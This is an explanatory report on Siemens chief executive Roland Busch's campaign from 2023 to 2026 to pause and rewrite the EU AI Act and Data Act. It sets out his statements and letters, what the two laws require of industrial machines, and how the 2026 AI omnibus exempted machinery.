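# Siemens chief executive Roland Busch's call to pause and rewrite EU rules on AI and data

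## Roland Busch, Siemens and the two EU laws

Roland Busch is the chief executive of Siemens AG, a German company that makes factory controls, electrical equipment, trains and industrial software. In July 2025 he and Christian Klein, chief executive of the software company SAP, called on the European Union to rewrite two of its digital laws, the AI Act and the Data Act. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets rules for AI systems according to the risk they pose. The Data Act, Regulation (EU) 2023/2854, gives users of connected products rights over the data those products generate and makes it easier to switch cloud provider.

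Busch has influence in Brussels and Berlin partly because of Siemens's size. At about €194 billion, the company had the highest market value on Germany's stock exchange in April 2026, according to The Star's *Siemens warns EU over restrictive rules*. He also belongs to several groups that lobby governments for industry. His official CV, Siemens's *Roland Busch, Dr. rer. nat* (2024), lists seats on the boards of the Federation of German Industries (BDI) and of ZVEI, the association of electrical and electronics manufacturers. ERT's member page, *Roland Busch*, lists him as a member of the European Round Table for Industry, a group of chief executives that lobbies the EU institutions. In the same month that he and Klein made their call, he appeared with the head of Deutsche Bank to promote an initiative by more than 60 German companies to bring at least €100 billion in new projects to the country,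 according to Gallu and Crook's *Siemens CEO says Germany has big industrial data set for AI push* (2025). German Chancellor Friedrich Merz has since taken up much of Busch's argument. At the Hanover trade fair in April 2026, Merz promised to push to free industrial AI (AI used to design, run and maintain factories, machines, buildings, grids and trains) from the EU's "overly restrictive straitjacket".

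### Career

Busch is a physicist by training. He received his doctorate in 1994 from Friedrich-Alexander-Universität (FAU) in Erlangen for work on high-temperature superconductors, which carry current without resistance at much higher temperatures than earlier superconductors could. He told FAU in a 2021 interview, *Once a quantum theorist, now the CEO of Siemens*, that he had wanted a subject that joined theory to practice. One of his two supervisors, Günter Ries, worked at Siemens, and Busch joined the company's research department in 1994.

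He worked in fuel cells, quality management and car electronics. From 2005 he ran the car-electronics business in Asia, based in Shanghai, and in 2007 he returned to Germany to head the mass-transit division. A year later he took charge of corporate strategy, and in 2011 he joined the Managing Board. According to Siemens Healthineers' *Dr. Roland Busch*, he was chief technology officer from December 2016 to September 2020, chief operating officer for a year within that time, and deputy chief executive from October 2019. He became chief executive on 4 February 2021.

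### What Siemens sells

Siemens had revenue of €83.4 billion in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, 5.6% more than the year before, according to Jornal Económico's *Lucro da Siemens cai 11,8% para 8.488 milhões de euros* (2026). Its Digital Industries unit sells the controllers, drives and software that run production lines. Smart Infrastructure supplies electrical equipment for buildings, grids and data centres, and Mobility builds trains and signalling. Siemens also owns a majority of Siemens Healthineers, a medical-technology company. It plans to give part of that stake to its shareholders during fiscal 2027 and to stop consolidating Healthineers in its accounts.

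Siemens already makes money from the AI boom through hardware. Smart Infrastructure's orders rose 40% from a year earlier to €8.7 billion in July to September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Siemens Posts Record Industrial Profit, Sees 9% to 11% Revenue Growth* (2026). Siemens linked the rise to large data-centre orders, mostly from the United States and Europe.

The move into software began in 2007, when Siemens bought UGS, an American maker of product lifecycle management software, which lets engineers design a product on screen and keep all its technical data in one place from first sketch to scrapping. Software now brings in more than a third of Digital Industries' revenue, The Star reported, but Siemens does not report it as a separate unit, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the profit it earns. Siemens does say that its "digital business" grew by 18% in the first nine months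 of fiscal 2026, against a target of 15%. In its strategy announcement, Siemens forecast that the digital part of its markets would grow by 11% a year, to €175 billion in 2030, and its markets as a whole by about 6% a year.

Much of this software is used to build digital twins, which are computer models of products, machines or factories on which engineers test changes before making them. Busch's two largest software purchases, which together cost about $15 billion, both extend that idea.

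Siemens agreed to buy the first, Altair Engineering, on 30 October 2024 in a deal valued at about $10 billion, and completed the purchase on 26 March 2025. It offered $113 a share, 19% above the share price before the press reported a possible deal. Altair, based in Troy, Michigan, had more than 3,500 employees and was best known for its simulation software. An engineer describes a part and its materials, and the software calculates how the part will bend or vibrate, or how electromagnetic waves will behave around it, before anyone builds it. Altair also sold tools for analysing data and running heavy calculations on large computers.

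When it announced the deal, Siemens (2024) said that Altair's AI-based simulation would let non-specialists run simulations, and that its data-science tools would make more of Siemens's manufacturing knowledge. Siemens expected Altair to add about €600 million to its digital business revenue, which was €7.3 billion in fiscal 2023. On completing the purchase, Siemens (2025) said that it would have the world's "most complete AI-powered portfolio of industrial software". The claim is promotional, but it shows how the company wanted investors to understand the purchase.

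A week later, on 2 April 2025, Siemens agreed to buy Dotmatics, a Boston company that makes laboratory software, from the investment firm Insight Partners. The price was $5.1 billion, about 17 times the revenue Dotmatics expected that year (a little over $300 million). According to Siemens (2025), more than two million scientists used Dotmatics' programs, which include GraphPad Prism for plotting and testing experimental results, and SnapGene and Geneious for working with DNA sequences. The AI rationale for the purchase was drug development. AI tools need organised data, and Dotmatics collects and organises many kinds of research data.

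Siemens completed the Dotmatics deal on 1 July 2025, the month of the joint call with Klein. It had expected to do so between October 2025 and March 2026. Siemens (2025) quoted Busch on the plan to combine Dotmatics' software with "our industrial AI technologies and digital twins", so that a single chain of data would link research to production.

### The AI Act as it stood in July 2025

The AI Act sets uniform rules across the EU for selling and using AI systems. The stated purpose in the adopted text is to improve the single market and promote "human centric and trustworthy" AI (Council of the European Union, 2024). The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that the EU chose binding law, while regulators elsewhere had mostly issued ethics guidelines and other non-binding advice.

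The Act's requirements depend on risk, which it defines as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Most AI systems are subject to few requirements or none. *Risk levels*, a guide from the German federal regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives spam filters, product suggestions, customer-service chatbots and computer games as examples, though a chatbot's provider must make sure that people know they are talking to a machine. At the highest level of risk, the Act bans some practices, including social scoring and inferring employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety uses. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, the kind used in chatbots.

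High-risk AI systems are legal but carry the heaviest duties. A system is high-risk if it is intended for one of a list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring, policing and the safe running of electricity, gas and water supply. It is also high-risk if it is a product covered by certain older EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and those laws require an outside body to check the product before sale. This second route matters most to machine builders. A safety component is one that performs a safety function, or whose failure would endanger people or property. AI that stops a robot arm when a worker steps too close would be a safety component. AI that predicts when a bearing will wear out normally would not, unless its errors could hurt people.

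The main burden falls on the provider, meaning whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Before the sale, the provider of a high-risk system must:

- look for risks and reduce them throughout the system's life, and train it on relevant, sufficiently representative data
- write technical documentation and build in automatic logging
- give customers usable instructions, and design the system so that a person can oversee it and step in
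- reach a suitable level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity
- run a quality-management system, put the product through a conformity assessment, and attach the CE mark that shows it meets EU rules

The conformity assessment is the formal check against the Act's requirements. For most of the listed uses, the provider may carry it out itself. If the AI is part of a regulated product, the check is generally part of the procedure the product already has to go through. After the sale, the provider must monitor the system's performance and report serious incidents to the authorities. Companies that use such systems have lighter duties, mainly to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the systems and keep the logs.

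A provider that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For Siemens, 3% of fiscal 2026 revenue is about €2.5 billion. This maximum doesn't indicate what a regulator would actually impose, but it helps explain why a board would take the law seriously.

The EU published the Act on 12 July 2024 and it entered into force on 1 August, as KAN's *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal* (2024) records. Its duties were to arrive in stages. The original wording, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113* reproduces, gave these dates:

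| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules on general-purpose models, supervisory bodies and most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the rest, including the duties for high-risk systems in the listed uses |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, including safety components |

When Busch and Klein spoke out in July 2025, the bans were in force and the rules for general-purpose models were weeks away. The duties for high-risk systems did not yet apply, and for AI inside a machine they were two years off. Busch was therefore objecting to costs he foresaw and had to prepare for, not costs the high-risk rules had already imposed. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI omnibus, later delayed and amended parts of the Act.

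### The Data Act

The Data Act governs who may use the data generated by connected products such as cars, lifts and milling machines. Often only the manufacturer can read those data, which ties the owner to the manufacturer's repair and analysis services. The Act lets the user, whether a business or a private person, obtain the data free of charge and have them passed to a third party, such as an independent repair firm. It binds manufacturers of connected products sold in the EU, providers of the digital services that go with them, and any other company that holds the data, with exemptions for many small firms. A manufacturer may use the non-personal data from a product only under a contract with the user. If the data contain trade secrets, the manufacturer can insist on confidentiality measures, but it can refuse to share them only in narrow circumstances. The Act also requires cloud providers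 to let customers leave without undue obstacles, restricts unfair contract terms that one company imposes on another, and lets public bodies request data in emergencies. It entered into force in January 2024, and most of it started to apply on 12 September 2025, about two months after the joint call.

### Siemens's stake in both laws

Siemens has several roles under these laws. As a maker of connected machines, it must give customers the data from its controllers and drives, and it needs their agreement to use those data itself. This is the part that Busch still wanted changed in November 2026. In a dpa news agency interview published as *Siemens-Chef zum KI-Wettkampf* (Pforzheimer-Zeitung, 2026), he asked the EU for a fundamental correction on data, so that manufacturers could use the data from their products and rely on effective protection for trade secrets. As a software company, Siemens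 is also a provider under the AI Act whenever it sells an AI system, and any cloud services it sells fall under the Data Act's switching rules.

Siemens's newest role is training AI on industrial data. Forsdick (2026), in *Can Europe's industrial legacy give it an AI advantage?*, describes the Industrial Foundation Model, which Siemens is still developing. It learns from manufacturing and engineering data, whereas a chatbot's model learns mainly from language. Siemens cannot collect such data from the internet. Peter Koerte, who runs Smart Infrastructure, told Forsdick that companies like BMW or AstraZeneca would never put theirs online and would have to trust someone else to train a model with them. Some customers have agreed to share their data. In return, they get access to the model and can ask for new uses. They keep ownership of the data, which Siemens may use only for training.

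Busch has also made industrial data the centre of his case for Europe. "We are sitting on a massive amount of data," he said of Germany in a July 2025 Bloomberg interview reported by Gallu and Crook, referring to data that companies large and small create in their buildings, factories and engineering departments. Much of that data lies with Siemens's customers, and the Data Act strengthens their rights over data from connected products. A general right for manufacturers to use product data would spare Siemens some of the bargaining that Koerte describes, and it would reduce customers' leverage.

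The Data Act can also work in Siemens's favour. A factory usually contains machines from many makers, and its operator can now require a rival manufacturer to pass data to Siemens. Siemens may analyse the data for the operator but may not use them to build a competing machine. Siemens also runs its own factories, where it has a user's rights against its suppliers. The law therefore reduces Siemens's control over data from its own products, which is what Busch has publicly complained about, but also gives it a way to get data from other companies' machines.

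## What Busch said and signed, 2023 to 2026

### Objections to the drafts

Busch objected to both laws while they were still drafts. On 30 June 2023, more than 150 executives published an open letter against the draft AI Act. *Over 150 top execs fear Europe will create a 'critical productivity gap'* (Shin, 2023) reported that the chief executive of Siemens had signed it, and the list of signatories under the German text, *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023), names Busch. Siemens chairman Jim Hagemann Snabe and Christian Bruch of Siemens Energy, a separate company, also signed, but nobody signed for SAP.

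The executives addressed the European Commission, the European Parliament and the European Council, and wrote mainly about generative AI, which produces text or images. Parliament's version of the draft would have put heavy duties on foundation models, the large models underneath chatbots, regardless of their use. The signatories expected this to bring disproportionate compliance costs and liability risks, and to drive companies and investors out of Europe. They asked lawmakers to confine the Act to general principles and leave the details to an expert EU body that could adapt them as the technology changed. They accepted that AI needed regulation, including safety tests before new models were released.

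The signatories did not mention machines, factories or product-safety law, which later became the centre of Busch's complaint about the Act. They did object to rules that ignored how a model would be used, and Busch similarly argued later that the rules ignored the difference between a factory and a consumer's phone.

His objections to the Data Act were specific from the start. On 4 May 2023 he and Klein had signed a letter organised by DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for the digital industry, together with the heads of Siemens Healthineers and two other German companies. It went to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, two of her colleagues and a minister from Sweden, which was then chairing the talks among EU governments. DIGITALEUROPE's *Deep concerns from European industry about the content and speed* (2023) gives the three requests:

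- Companies should be able to refuse to share data where this would endanger trade secrets, cybersecurity, health or safety.
- Public bodies should get access to company data only in clearly defined emergencies.
- Cloud providers and their customers should be free to agree their own contract terms.

The call to "pause and rethink" the law, which Fortune (2023) attributed to the letter, comes from the association's announcement, *CEOs call for urgent rethink on Data Act* (2023). In the letter, the signatories complained about the speed of the negotiations but asked for a meeting and changes to the text. Busch's comment in the announcement was milder still. He said the Data Act "should help" to make Europe's digital industry more competitive by protecting sensitive data and trade secrets and avoiding legal uncertainty. The Commission replied that companies must not use trade secrets as an excuse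 to withhold data, Fortune reported. The adopted Act did not satisfy Busch, who was still asking for better protection of trade secrets three years later.

### Pause or rewrite? The demands of 2025

By the spring of 2025 both laws were in force, and Busch's demands had grown. In an essay in The Economist, *The boss of Siemens on how to re-energise the German economy* (2025), he asked the EU for an immediate "regulatory moratorium". He also wanted a package of legislation to repeal the Data Act and postpone the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for digital products.

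In the essay, he already considered the Data Act the worse of the two laws. He argued that companies in Europe were storing and sharing less industrial data because of restrictive regulation, which he called unprecedented for a digital economy. He gave no figures. Most of the Data Act would not apply for another five months, so its duties could have had this effect only through companies' preparations for them. He also blamed many things unrelated to either law, writing that a business licence in Germany took 120 days and that venture-capital investment in 2022 was 0.09% of GDP, about an eighth of the American level.

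Busch and Klein made their joint call in an interview with the German daily *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*. Revill (2025), *Siemens and SAP call for EU to revise its AI regulations*, summarised it for Reuters on 13 July 2025. Busch called the AI Act a key reason why Europe was lagging, and said that overlapping and sometimes contradictory rules were holding back progress. He described the Data Act as "toxic" for digital business models. He said Europe had a "treasure trove of data" but could not yet use it, which he saw as a bigger obstacle than any shortage of computing power. Both men wanted the EU to reform its data rules before it invested in data centres.

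In the interview, Klein mostly warned against copying Stargate, an American programme to build data centres for large language models. He said SAP had not seen any customer's AI project held up by a lack of data-centre capacity, according to osna.fm's *EU AI Rules Need a Reboot, Say Tech Giants*. Techzine reported that he also argued that large language models were quickly becoming a commodity, and that Europe would gain more from applying them than from building its own version of Stargate. SAP's experience supports this for companies that want to use AI in their business software, but it is little evidence of what companies that train large models need.

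Busch's view on data centres has some credibility because it went against the interests of part of Siemens, which would have won orders from a European building programme. His argument on data rules, however, matched his company's interests.

#### The letter he did not sign

In the same interview Busch explained why he had not joined other executives in asking for a delay to the AI Act. Press reports differ on which letter he meant. Revill described it as a letter from several companies, including Google's owner Alphabet and Facebook's owner Meta. Techzine's *CEOs of Siemens and SAP* mentioned a request by 46 European chief executives for a two-year delay and, in the next sentence, a letter from Google and Meta that Busch had refused to sign.

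The European chief executives' letter was the EU AI Champions Initiative's *Stop the Clock*, addressed to von der Leyen and three other members of the Commission. Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* dates it to 3 July 2025 and says it requested a two-year "clock-stop" on certain duties for general-purpose models and high-risk systems. RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act* lists the signatories' employers, which include Airbus, Mercedes-Benz and Siemens Energy but not Siemens AG, Alphabet or Meta.

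Busch was most likely talking about this letter, which had appeared ten days before the interview. It came from his peers at large European companies and asked for the kind of pause he criticised. Reuters reported that Alphabet and Meta also wanted the rules delayed, and the agency may have merged their appeal with the European one. The reports do not rule out a second letter.

He refused because, according to osna.fm, he thought the letter did not go far enough. He saw no point in stopping the process if the same law, or a stricter one, would take effect later, and wanted the EU to use the time to change the substance. This went further than his April essay, which had asked only to postpone the AI Act.

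#### The letter he did sign

Three weeks later, on 4 August 2025, Busch signed a letter that asked for a two-year postponement of the Data Act. His positions that year were therefore as follows:

| 2025 | AI Act | Data Act |
|---|---|---|
| April, essay | Postpone | Repeal |
| July, interview | Rewrite, with a pause only if it leads to a rewrite | Reform before investing in data centres |
| August, letter | No request | Postpone for two years |

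Busch wanted both the AI Act and the Data Act rewritten. In July he refused to sign a request to pause the AI Act, but in August he signed a formal request for the EU to pause the Data Act. The deadlines probably explain why he rejected a delay alone for the first law but supported one for the second. Most of the Data Act was due to apply on 12 September, and the EU could not have rewritten it in under six weeks. The AI Act's duties for AI inside machines were still two years away, which left time to change the text.

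Not all European businesses shared Busch's view of the Data Act. The law took effect on schedule, and on the same day a group of European business associations urged the Commission to resist pressure to weaken it, in FIA Region I's *Joint Statement* (2025). The associations represented companies in the digital sector and beyond, many of them small or medium-sized. They argued that the law lets smaller firms move their data to another provider and protects them from unfair contract terms.

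### Sovereignty, investment and a new lobby group

In early 2026 the Commission was preparing a "tech sovereignty package" to strengthen European cloud and AI providers and reduce dependence on American ones. Busch told the *Financial Times* in March that it "would be a disaster" if Europe held back innovation while it waited to build its own infrastructure. The Times of India's *CEO of Europe's largest engineering company warns European Commission on AI regulation*, which summarises the interview, adds that he thought such infrastructure could make Europe "more resilient" in time. He told dpa in November that the AI tools he himself uses most are Claude Code and Gemini, both American.

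He also questioned the basis of the Data Act in the interview, asking why anyone should regulate a contract between two companies on how to share data. The associations that defended the law in September 2025 had argued that the two companies are often unequal. A small workshop that buys a machine from a large manufacturer may have to accept whatever the contract says about data.

At the Hanover trade fair in April, Busch made the complaint he has become best known for. He told Bloomberg, in an interview carried by The Star, that the AI Act and the Data Act "miss the mark" because they treat industrial AI like consumer applications and add oversight where sector-specific rules already exist. Engineering companies, for example, must also comply with the Machinery Regulation, the EU's product-safety law for machines. Industry calls this double regulation. Busch also said it was "complete nonsense"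 to treat data from machines like personal data.

Busch also threatened that Siemens would put the United States and China first for its AI investment if the EU did not adapt its rules, and that most of a planned €1 billion for industrial AI would go to the United States. He said he could not justify to shareholders spending money in a place that held the company back. By then the Commission had proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems by up to 16 months, but Busch considered its changes too limited to make much difference.

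The threat was less conditional than it sounded, because a month earlier Busch had told the *Financial Times* that Siemens was already giving priority to the United States and China and would invest in Germany "in a second wave". If that plan predated the threat, a change in EU law might not redirect much of the money.

On 5 May 2026 Busch, Klein and the chief executives of Airbus, ASML, Ericsson, Mistral AI and Nokia published a joint article. According to ASML (2026), it ran in newspapers in eight countries. The seven asked European leaders for digital rules that work as "agile guardrails rather than rigid, detailed requirements", in the wording of Ericsson's *Europe’s Tech Creators' Wake-Up Call*, but did not name the AI Act or the Data Act. The executives of June 2023 had wanted something similar, and Arthur Mensch of Mistral signed both texts. The seven also repeated Busch's two industrial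 demands in general terms, calling for freedom of contract over data and for industrial AI without "overlapping constraints". Much of the rest of the article concerned other matters, such as easier mergers, more private capital and a permanent forum for business and political leaders.

The seven companies have since formed a standing group, the European Tech Creators, which has regular access to von der Leyen. The Next Web's *Europe’s biggest tech CEOs have formed a standing lobby group* reports that members met her in late April 2026 and that the EU institutions began moving towards a deal on the AI omnibus within a week. The institutions reached a provisional agreement on 7 May. The meeting may have helped, but the Commission had already proposed the omnibus the previous November, and the German government was independently pushing for lighter rules.

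Siemens gained another link to the Commission when von der Leyen appointed Snabe, the Siemens chairman, to the unpaid post of special envoy for industrial AI. Centre-left members of the European Parliament and watchdog groups objected that the Commission was getting too close to companies it regulates. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying in Brussels, pointed to Snabe's shares in the American AI company C3.ai and his seat on the board of Temasek, an investor in Amazon and Nvidia. The Commission replied that it saw no conflict of interest in his role at Siemens.

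### After the AI Act was amended

Busch kept criticising EU regulation after the AI omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026. *Siemens-Chef warnt vor zu viel Regulierung bei KI* (trend, 2026) summarises an interview he gave a month later to *Welt am Sonntag* and other European newspapers. His argument was now about speed. He said the EU needs perhaps two years to pass a law like the AI Act or the Data Act, and AI models may advance six or eight times in that time. By the time the law takes effect, he said, the technology has often moved in another direction.

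The dates support Busch on the pace of legislation. The Data Act took just under two years from proposal to entry into force, and the AI Act took more than three, from April 2021 to August 2024. But the rewrite he wants would also age. The slow pace is a stronger argument for short laws built on principles, with details that regulators can update, than against having a law.

In the same interview, Busch said Europe's trade problems with China were not only due to unfair practices. He said Chinese companies had strong engineers and dedicated teams, and quickly adopted new technology, including AI. He warned the EU against using tariffs to protect companies that were simply uncompetitive.

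Busch's last major interview of the period, with dpa, appeared on 23 November 2026 in the Pforzheimer-Zeitung and elsewhere. He said that overregulation remained the biggest obstacle, above all at European level. He asked the EU for the correction on product data and trade secrets, and for a truly single market, because a company launching a new technology or platform must deal with different laws in 27 countries. He suggested getting around the deadlock through "enhanced cooperation", an EU procedure that lets at least nine member states agree on common rules without the others. He thought industrial AI did not need much public money because German companies would pay for it themselves.

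Busch's emphasis had moved from the AI Act to data, and Siemens's lobbying followed. In a June 2026 position paper, Siemens (2026) asked the EU to stop requiring manufacturers to hand over the product data they collect. In August the company updated its entry in the German parliament's lobby register with similar aims (Lobbyregister, *Digital Omnibus / Änderung der Verordnung (EU) 2023/2854 (Data Act)*, 2026). The timing suggests a practical reason for the shift, as the EU had just finished amending the AI Act but was still negotiating the data omnibus, a separate proposal to change the Data Act.

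Only the emphasis shifted. Busch had wanted stronger protection for trade secrets since May 2023, before he signed anything against the AI Act. In April 2025 he had asked for the Data Act's repeal, while he wanted the AI Act only postponed.

### The argument in steps

Busch has never set out his case as a formal argument, but his statements from 2025 and 2026 fit together as six premises and a conclusion:

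1. (Legal) Product-safety laws such as the Machinery Regulation already cover AI in industrial products, and the AI Act adds duties that overlap with them or contradict them.
2. (Legal) The Data Act forces manufacturers to hand over product data, restricts their own use of it and protects trade secrets too weakly, although companies could settle these matters by contract.
3. (Economic) Industrial AI is Europe's best opportunity in AI, because European companies have the data and the engineering knowledge it requires.
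4. (Economic) Regulation is the biggest obstacle to using that data and knowledge.
5. (Economic) If the rules stay as they are, companies will invest elsewhere first and Europe will fall further behind.
6. (Legal) A postponement alone leaves the same duties to take effect later.

Busch concluded that the EU should rewrite the AI Act and the Data Act so that industrial AI does not face two sets of safety rules and companies can decide by contract how to share industrial data.

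Readers can check the legal premises against the texts, though the answer for the AI Act may differ before and after July 2026. The second premise also raises the question of whether a machine's maker or its owner should have the stronger claim to the data, which no legal text can settle.

Busch's claim about the biggest obstacle is the most important of the economic premises, and he has made a weaker and a stronger version of it. In July 2025 he compared unused data with computing power, and in November 2026 he ranked overregulation above every other obstacle. The first claim could be true and the second false, for instance if more companies struggle with a lack of skilled staff than with the law. In that case, removing a duty that duplicates another would still make sense, but Europe could not expect to catch up with the United States or China by doing so.

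The prediction about investment is hard to test on Siemens alone, because Busch helps decide where Siemens invests. Better evidence would come from companies whose chief executives are not campaigning to change the law.

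## What the laws require and how they were changed

### One robot under two laws

Busch's complaint about double regulation is easiest to test on a single machine, such as a robot arm that stacks boxes near a worker. A camera films the floor, and a machine-learning model detects people and stops the arm when someone comes too close. If the model misses a person, the arm may hit them.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), covers this model because its definition of a safety component includes software. It requires the riskiest categories of machines and components to undergo checks involving an outside testing body before sale. One of those categories is safety systems with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. Because of that outside check, the model would also have had to meet the AI Act's high-risk duties. A model that stops learning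 before sale might avoid both the check and those duties, depending on how the authorities interpret "self-evolving".

Machine builders never actually had to follow both sets of rules. The AI Act's duties for AI in products were due in August 2027, and the Machinery Regulation replaces an older directive only on 20 January 2027, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes. EUROGIP is a French organisation that works on occupational risks. Without the AI omnibus, the robot's manufacturer would have faced these duties from August 2027:

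| Subject | AI Act, original text | Machinery Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Find and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life | Assess the machine's hazards, including those from autonomous behaviour, and remove or guard against them |
| Training data | Use relevant, sufficiently representative data | No quality standard, but the technical file must describe the data where sensors control safety |
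| Records | Log events automatically | Record safety-related decisions and keep them for a year |
| Human control | Let a person oversee the system and step in | Make it possible to correct the machine at all times |
| Faults and attacks | Reach suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Build controls that withstand faults and foreseeable attacks |
| After sale | Monitor performance under a plan and report serious incidents | Correct unsafe machines and alert the authorities |

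Busch is right that the laws overlap, since they have similar aims on risk, records, human control and security. The AI Act's biggest addition is its rules on training data. It also requires a quality-management system and a plan for monitoring the product after sale.

However, the AI Act let the manufacturer avoid some duplication by keeping one technical file, building the AI checks into its existing risk and quality systems, and having the testing body assess everything in one procedure. In the preamble to the AI omnibus, EU lawmakers said that the Act complements product-safety laws "without duplicating them", but conceded that for machinery the two laws "might lead to overlaps" (European Union).

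Busch's claim that the rules contradict each other has less evidence behind it. The Machinery Regulation and the AI Act define a safety component differently. The Machinery Regulation covers only parts that are sold separately and whose failure endangers people. The AI Act also covers parts that are not sold separately and parts whose failure endangers only property. A manufacturer would have had to classify the same part twice, but could still have obeyed both laws.

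Missing standards were a more serious problem. Companies usually show that they comply with EU product law by following harmonised standards, which are technical specifications recognised by the EU. According to *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI site, the European standards bodies planned about 35 for the AI Act and expected to finish most by the end of 2025 or early 2026. A company may need 6 to 12 months to implement one, and most duties for high-risk AI systems were due to apply in August 2026. This was a good argument for a delay, but Busch thought a delay alone was insufficient.

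### The €600,000 estimate

DIGITALEUROPE, the trade association behind the 2023 letter on the Data Act, said in *AI omnibus* (2026) that taking machinery out of the AI Act's direct reach would save a typical small or medium-sized firm up to €600,000 in "duplicative" costs in the first year.

The association based this on Kilian, Jäck and Ebel's 2025 study, *European AI Standards*, which drew on interviews with 23 organisations that develop AI, including the language-model maker Mistral and the defence company Helsing. The interviews were about the cost of meeting the AI Act through technical standards. *Making digital regulation work* puts that cost at about €200,000 a year or more for smaller firms. Only part of it would duplicate work that the Machinery Regulation requires anyway. DIGITALEUROPE did not explain how it reached €600,000 or how it separated duplicate costs from the rest.

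The saving also depends on the duties disappearing, but most will return through the Machinery Regulation. The figure is therefore better read as a rough upper limit on what the AI Act might have cost a small firm than as an estimate of what the change will save it.

### The AI omnibus

The Commission proposed the AI omnibus on 19 November 2025, mainly to delay the high-risk duties. The proposal's title, cited in Ahmadi and Haas (2026), mentions changes to the AI Act and civil aviation law but not to the Machinery Regulation. The machinery exemption entered the text during the negotiations. KAN, a German commission on occupational safety, describes the exemption in *Digital Omnibus on AI* as a short-notice amendment that remained contentious for a long time.

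The dispute was about an annex to the AI Act that lists product-safety laws in two sections. The AI Act's high-risk rules applied directly to products under Section A laws, such as machines, toys and medical devices. For products under Section B laws, such as cars and aircraft, lawmakers have to write AI requirements into those laws. Trains were in Section B from the start, so Siemens's train business already had the treatment Busch wanted for factories.

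The European Parliament wanted to move product laws from Section A to Section B, and the Council, which represents the member states, resisted. Talks broke down on 29 April 2026 after 12 hours, as Bracy reported in *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*. The two sides had already agreed on the new dates, but without a deal, the duties for the listed uses would have applied from 2 August 2026 as originally planned.

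Brando Benifei, a centre-left Italian who works on AI in Parliament, told reporters that a complete shift would split the Act into "twelve separate compliance logics". Shortly before the talks resumed, Germany's TÜV Association, whose members test and certify products, similarly warned that separate rules for each sector would create a regulatory vacuum and a new patchwork, according to heise online's *Wake-up call from industry*. The association also thought Europe would lose the chance to set a global benchmark for trustworthy AI. DIGITALEUROPE's director general, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, replied to critics of the delay that policymakers needed more time and that industry had to be heard. She later argued that Europe could lead on AI safety without extra burdens.

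In the deal reached on 7 May, the negotiators moved only machinery out of Section A. That limits the patchwork that Benifei and the TÜV Association feared, although a company that uses similar AI in a robot and a medical device must now follow two sets of rules. DIGITALEUROPE complained that medical-technology companies, which include Siemens Healthineers, would still face overlapping duties. For the product laws left in Section A, the omnibus lets the Commission lift individual AI Act duties where the product law gives at least equal protection.

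Parliament approved the deal in June, and the EU published the law on 24 July. It set two new dates, which Cooley compares with the old ones:

- High-risk systems in the listed uses, such as recruitment and the safe running of electricity grids, must comply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned.
- High-risk AI in regulated products must comply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

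#### What applies to the robot now

The AI Act still classifies the robot's person-detecting model as high-risk, but few of the Act's other provisions apply to the model. From January 2027 the manufacturer must follow the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must then add AI requirements to that law that apply by 2 August 2028. According to the text reproduced in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, these additions must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those on quality management, monitoring after sale and incident reports. The Commission will make the additions through delegated acts, which Parliament or the Council can block.

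Until machinery standards for AI exist, manufacturers may use those written for the AI Act, but these are late too. In the meantime, Ahmadi and Haas advise companies to assess risks against current technical standards and consider the latest science, because companies that don't could be liable for accidents.

The change therefore frees the manufacturer from a second law but keeps most of that law's technical duties. It removes the AI Act's fines for such systems, leaving penalties to national rules under the Machinery Regulation. It also removes the AI Act's duties for the factory that uses the robot, including having to tell workers and their representatives before introducing a high-risk system. General workplace-safety law still requires employers to consult workers about new technology.

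How well the new rules protect workers will depend on the delegated acts, as EUROGIP points out. The omnibus requires a level of protection consistent with the AI Act, but the Commission has not yet turned this into requirements engineers can test.

Lawmakers also narrowed the AI Act's definition of a safety component. According to the preamble, AI meant only for convenience, automation or better performance has no safety function, even inside a regulated product. This helps Siemens with software that tunes a production line or predicts wear, as long as a software failure would not endanger people or property.

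The European Consumer Organisation regretted that the provisional deal weakened the AI Act, while the technology lobby group CCIA wanted deeper cuts, according to Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026).

#### How much was Siemens's doing?

Reuters reported that the negotiators excluded machinery after calls from companies such as Siemens and ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-production machines. While the talks were stalled, a Siemens spokesperson told Politico that the reform had to deliver on its promise of "stopping double regulation".

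Siemens had powerful allies. More than 50 European and national associations had signed a letter organised by DIGITALEUROPE, and Parliament already wanted to move product laws out from under the AI Act's direct rules before Busch and six other chief executives published their joint article on 5 May. Chancellor Merz's support probably mattered most at the end, because the Council was the institution resisting the change and Germany is its most populous member. Siemens may have influenced Merz, whose arguments closely resembled Busch's, but he also had reason to listen to German machine builders, who had the same interest. Siemens helped bring about the exemption, but there is little evidence that it would have failed without the company. Siemens could also have used an exemption for medical devices, but they stayed under the AI Act's direct rules.

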